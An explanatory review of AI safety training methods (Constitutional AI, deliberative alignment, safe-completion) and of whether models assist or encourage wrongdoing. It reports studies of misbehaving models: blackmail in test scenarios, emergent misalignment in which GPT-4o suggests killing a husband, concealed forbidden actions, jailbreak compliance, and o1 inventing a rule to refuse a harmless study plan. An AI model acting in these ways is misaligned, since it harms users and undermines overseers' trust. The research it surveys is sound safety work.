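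Examples of good behaviour did little on their own, even though they closely resembled the test. Adding reasons helped far more. In the advice data, users described a reasonable goal that they could reach by breaking a norm or getting round oversight, and the assistant helped them think it through. Most surprisingly, this data worked as well as a dataset 28 times its size, although the AI itself never faced temptation in it.

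In one transcript the researchers picked at random, a security specialist for a power grid wanted to let automated defences act more widely without human approval. Claude declined to name a new limit. It asked what had caused an earlier automated response to cut off 47,000 customers, and suggested ways to speed up approval without removing it. The reply discusses the subject without lecturing, as the 2022 team had wanted.

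The final rewrite closely resembles the revision step in *Constitutional AI*. Claude reread each draft alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the draft to fit. Leaving out this step raised the rate from about 1% to 19%, so most of the benefit came from the quality of the advice, not just its subject.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models directly on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. In a separate experiment, training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In tests with a smaller model, the improvement from the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

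These results are encouraging, but they concern Claude's own conduct much more than its advice. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated audit of misbehaviour, though the researchers don't report how often it encouraged or approved of users' wrongdoing. The users in the training data were mostly asking for guidance, unlike someone who has decided to commit fraud and wants to hear that it is fine.

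There were also signs of narrow learning. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the fictional scenario had a name other than Claude, so some of its good behaviour may have been tied to the Claude character rather than to the model itself. Anthropic trained the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations like those in the test, and it almost stopped blackmailing people. But in situations very different from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods.

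Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), from another Anthropic team, was less optimistic. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also pointed to recent misconduct by Claude and other AI systems, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to conceal forbidden actions. He gave a general judgement without a measured rate, but it covers newer models than those Kutasov and colleagues tested.

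However, safety training can generalise well, at least for failures that already have a good public test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods for ten known failures, including sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training). The best methods still worked on a test that the agents had not trained against, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

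Training a model to behave badly on a narrow task can also make it behave badly elsewhere. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in *Nature*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. The examples contained no advice about life or crime, yet the model sometimes recommended serious crimes when asked unrelated questions. For instance, when a user said she had had enough of her husband, it suggested having him killed. On a selected set of questions, it gave such misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

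The suggestion about the husband is strictly encouragement, because the user had not proposed any crime. GPT-4o had already been through OpenAI's safety training, and a small amount of later training on insecure code was enough to produce this reply. Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure code, but with the user asking for it for a computer security class, and that model did not recommend crimes. Because the code was identical, the difference must have come from what the examples implied about the assistant that wrote it. Askell and colleagues have a similar worry about well-meant rules. They suggest that a model taught always to recommend professional help, even when this does not serve the user, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the user.

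## Do models that reason about safety rules still assist or promote wrongdoing?

Anthropic's 2022 method never showed the assistant the principles behind its training. In December 2024, OpenAI published a method called deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. OpenAI used the method on its o-series models, which write out their reasoning before they reply.

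### How deliberative alignment works

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) sets out the training in four steps.

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data at all.
2. For each safety-related prompt, the team puts the relevant rules in front of a model, which reasons about them and answers. A judge model that can read the rules filters out poor examples. The team then deletes the rules and keeps the prompt, the reasoning and the answer.
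3. The team fine-tunes the model from step 1 on these examples.
4. In reinforcement learning, the model answers further prompts and the judge scores its answers against the rules.

Step 2 makes the model learn the rules by deleting them. Suppose the prompt is the message about the camera that was never stolen. A model that can see the rules might reason that they forbid help with fraud, so it should decline to word the claim. The model in training sees only the user's message but has to reproduce reasoning that cites the rule, which it can do reliably only if it has learned what the rule says. Nobody has to write or label the example answers by hand.

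OpenAI presents teaching models the rules directly as an advance on RLHF and Constitutional AI. A model trained by either method has to infer the standard from labelled examples, which takes more data and leaves the standard unclear in borderline cases.

One reply is that deliberative alignment and Constitutional AI share a core idea. In both, developers write the rules in plain language, and training favours the replies that a model judges to fit them. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, a post in his AI newsletter, Mowshowitz points to both similarities and differences between the two. OpenAI's contrast was accurate for the 2022 version of Constitutional AI, but it is weaker now because Anthropic also trains Claude models on documents about their constitution.

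OpenAI's own sample of o1's reasoning shows a limit of the approach. A user asks, in disguised form, for an untraceable way to take payments for a porn site so that the police can't find him. The model's reasoning identifies the request, cites the rule against facilitating wrongdoing and concludes that the model must refuse. It explains quite well what is wrong with the request, but the user sees only "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that." Anthropic had tried to train out this kind of flat refusal two years earlier.

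### What o1 gained over GPT-4o

The *o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024), the safety report published with o1, compares the model with GPT-4o. An automatic grader checked whether replies to harmful requests were safe under OpenAI's policy and whether the models answered harmless requests. Higher scores are better.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful requests: safe reply | 99% | 100% |
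| Harder harmful requests: safe reply | 71.3% | 92% |
| Toxic conversations from a public archive: safe reply | 94.5% | 98% |
| Standard harmless requests: answered | 91% | 93% |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous: answered | 92.4% | 94% |
| Harmful requests with images: safe reply | 99% | 96% |
| Harmless requests with images: answered | 48% | 96% |

The large gain on text is in the second row, where unsafe replies fell from 28.7% to 8%. The model also answered slightly more innocent questions, so on text it became both more helpful and more harmless. With images, o1 answered twice as many harmless requests, but its unsafe replies rose from 1% to 4%. It resisted adversarial prompts much better than GPT-4o did.

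These figures can't show how much of the gain came from deliberative alignment, because o1 and GPT-4o differ in far more than their safety training. The earlier o1-preview did slightly better than o1 on both the harder harmful requests (93.4%) and the harmless requests that sound dangerous (97.6%). The tests measure whether models comply with requests for things like criminal advice and hateful content, not how they reply to someone who only wants approval.

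Models that reason about rules can also refuse too much in a new way, by inventing a rule and following it. OpenAI ran an automatic monitor over about 100,000 of o1-preview's replies to synthetic prompts, looking for deception. The monitor was imprecise, but it flagged only 0.09% of the replies as cases where the model had invented a policy and then withheld information to comply with it. In one case, a user wanted a study plan for a university application. The model recalled that universities warn against using AI to cheat, decided that the plan would be a kind of academic "doping", and refused to write it, although no rule forbade it.

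Mowshowitz thinks the method works well for the narrow purpose of getting a model to follow a content policy, but he would be alarmed if it were OpenAI's main alignment strategy. He thinks it helps a well-aligned model avoid mistakes within a written framework, but would only make a badly aligned one better at doing the wrong thing. His worry is mostly about much more capable systems, though a modest version of it applies to advice. A model that has learned to check requests against a rule about facilitating crime won't necessarily avoid calling a crime understandable, unless another rule mentions approval.

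### From refusing to answering safely

The early o-series models had still learned to either comply or refuse, and small changes in wording could change which they did. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example with o3, a later o-series model. A user asked for the electrical details needed to set off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 answered in full when the request was phrased like an engineering exercise, but refused outright when the user asked for the same details a little more bluntly.

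Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI therefore based the safety judgement on the content of the reply instead of the user's intent. OpenAI used this method, called safe-completion, for GPT-5. The fine-tuning stage closely follows deliberative alignment, but the model learns from examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that briefly gives a reason and suggests alternatives.

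The larger change is in reinforcement learning. One grader gives the reply a safety score $s$ between 0 and 1, according to how well it keeps to the rules, and another gives it a helpfulness score $h$ between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

$$r = h \times s$$

Suppose a user asks how people get away with false travel-insurance claims. The scores below are invented.

| Reply | $h$ | $s$ | $r$ |
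|---|---|---|---|
| A flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| A full guide to faking receipts and wording the claim | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| An overview of how insurers check claims and what fraud can lead to, with advice on claiming for real losses | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

Averaging the two scores would give the guide to faking receipts 0.45, but multiplying them gives it zero, however useful it might be to a fraudster. The flat refusal scores almost as low, so multiplication strongly favors responses that are both safe and worthwhile.

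The formula can favor a mild violation of the rules over a refusal. A reply with $s$ at 0.6 and $h$ at 0.9 would earn 0.54, more than five times the reward for the flat refusal. If the model can't find a good safe answer, it may learn to break the rules slightly.

Helpfulness here includes what Yuan and colleagues call indirect helpfulness, which means supporting the user's underlying well-being and goals through alternatives and well-reasoned refusals. This is closer to Anthropic's "hostage negotiator" than anything in OpenAI's earlier training was. In one fine-tuning example, a user asks whether they could pay for gum and walk out of a shop with earbuds in their bag. The model declines, mentions the ethical problem and the legal consequences, and suggests saving up for the earbuds.

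### The new policy on wrongdoing

OpenAI rewrote its rules on illegal conduct to fit the method. Under the old policy, a model refused any prompt that sought "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing or came too close to doing so. Under the new one, it refuses if the reply would make harmful action materially easier. Step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, disclosure of sensitive data and help with ideas can all do this. The model may give a broad overview of commonly known car theft methods, but not targeted, actionable help.

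This is a sensible standard for assistance, but it fits encouragement and endorsement less well. Suggesting a false claim to someone who has only complained about money might count as help with ideas. Telling the user with the camera that insurers expect this sort of thing is harder to catch under this standard, because it gives them no method, document or information they lacked, though it may still make the fraud more likely. A grader using only the facilitation standard could give that reply full marks for safety. Whether it lost marks for helpfulness would then depend on whether the grader thought approval was good for the user.

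A separate rule covers users who state a clear intent to do harm, such as wanting to blow up a building. The model should politely refuse and disengage, even if the information they ask for would otherwise be allowed. This closes an obvious loophole, but it also requires the model to withdraw when dissuasion would matter most. Anthropic's constitution, by contrast, at least permits Claude to address such an intent.

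### Testing safe-completion on ChatGPT prompts

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, about two thirds of them on illicit conduct. They compared two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair were both similar to OpenAI's o4-mini and differed only in their style of safety training. The other pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways. A reasoning model sorted the prompts into benign, ambiguous and malicious, and graded four replies to each prompt.

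In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made replies to ambiguous prompts safer and left safety about the same on other prompts. Safe replies to malicious prompts became more helpful, by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on ambiguous prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

The helpfulness gain partly reflects the scale. A flat refusal scores 1 by definition, a reply that explains the risks scores 2, and one that offers useful alternatives can score 3, so a model trained to explain and redirect was bound to do better. The sorting also leaned towards caution, so some of the "malicious" prompts were arguably ambiguous and could be answered reasonably. Still, a gain of more than a point means that many flat refusals had become replies that explained the risks or offered alternatives, as intended.

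On malicious prompts about illicit conduct, however, the controlled safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the one trained to refuse. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably minor. The reward formula tolerates mild violations, so it would produce that pattern. Across their tests, the remaining unsafe replies tended to be less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

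OpenAI's own models did all this grading. In the main tests, they graded replies against the policy that the training was meant to instil. As a check, three to five outside reviewers who had not seen the policy compared replies to each of 2,000 prompts on illicit behaviour.

| Reviewers' judgement | Trained to refuse | Safe-completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply is safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
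| Reply is the more helpful of the pair | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The human reviewers broadly agreed with the automated graders, which makes the results much more convincing. They judged about one in ten replies from the newer models to be unsafe or borderline unsafe. But their instructions defined safety strictly as the risk of enabling harm, so a reviewer who followed them would have rated a reply safe if it approved of a crime without helping with it.

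Later research has taken up both deliberative alignment and safe-completion. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces unsafe behaviour in reasoning models to their base models, and uses this to make replies safer as the model answers. If this is right, teaching the rules has left some of the base model's unsafe tendency in place. *ALTSTEER* (2026) is closer to safe-completion, but keeps the model's decision to refuse and steers the refusal towards an explanation and constructive alternatives as the model answers.

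### Refusals in late 2026

By 2026, developers were combining trained refusals with separate classifiers that screen conversations and block some of them. Results for a finished product therefore reflect both, so good results can hide a weakness in the model itself.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found such a weakness in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants built on the same underlying model. An early variant with the biological classifiers switched off rarely refused requests for help in evading screening, while the variants with full safeguards always refused. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test, even with the classifiers off. The episode is reassuring about outside testing but less so about the stability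 of trained refusals, since GPT-6 Astra did not have this problem when tested under similar conditions a few months earlier.

OpenAI had reported a large improvement for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which refused 91.5% of a set of adversarial requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of ambiguous requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, so the same question can now get different answers depending on who asks it. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that both GPT-6.2 models then became less resistant to adversarial prompts, and that OpenAI adjusted their refusal boundaries in response, which only partly solved the problem.

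Anthropic's models themselves now rarely refuse harmless requests. In June 2026, Anthropic reported very low over-refusal rates for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in areas such as user well-being and its usage policy, though their handling of conversations about suicide and self-harm had worsened in some respects. In July, the company reported that Claude Opus 5 had a high rate of harmless replies to single harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. In longer conversations, Opus 5 sometimes gave more detail than was desirable when trying to reduce harm. A model that tries to give a useful answer instead of refusing has to judge how much to say, and it can judge wrongly.

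Some needless refusals now come from classifiers instead of the model, which makes little difference to a user with an innocent question. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September, it said the model's cybersecurity classifiers would still block some harmless and borderline uses as a precaution. They made fewer such mistakes than Fable 5's classifiers had at launch, but were still more likely to intervene than those on Opus 5.

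### Complicity and persuasion

Refusal tests often use requests that were written by hand or that a model expanded from a short list of keywords, but real requests for help with a crime are more varied. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025) therefore builds its requests automatically from real legal issues and established legal frameworks. This lets the researchers examine two things that an average refusal rate would hide: whether particular kinds of offence or intent regularly get past a model's safeguards, and whether the model responds differently depending on the user's demographic identity.

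The study draws on the law of complicity, under which a person can share responsibility for a crime by aiding, abetting or facilitating it. Abetting ordinarily includes encouragement, but the behaviour the study measures, "complicit facilitation", is limited to giving assistance in response to an illicit instruction.

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing encouragement by measuring whether leading models would try to persuade someone on a harmful topic. The researchers were from FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, and several universities. Their topics included conspiracy theories, controversial issues and conduct that almost everyone would agree is harmful. The model under test plays the persuader in a conversation of several turns, and another model plays the person to be persuaded. A third model judges whether each of the persuader's messages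 is an attempt to influence the other side's beliefs or behaviour.

Counting attempts to persuade makes sense here because an argument for violence is a failure of harmlessness training even if it convinces nobody, and a simulated listener is a poor guide to whether a real one would be persuaded. Kowal and colleagues conclude that current safeguards have gaps. Evidently, a model that refuses to explain how to commit a crime may still argue for committing it.

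Their test still measures obedience, however, because the persuader has orders to persuade. The results therefore apply most directly to people who want to use a model to influence others. The user with the camera only mentions a plan and waits for a reaction. A model that would refuse to write propaganda for insurance fraud might still tell that user to go ahead.
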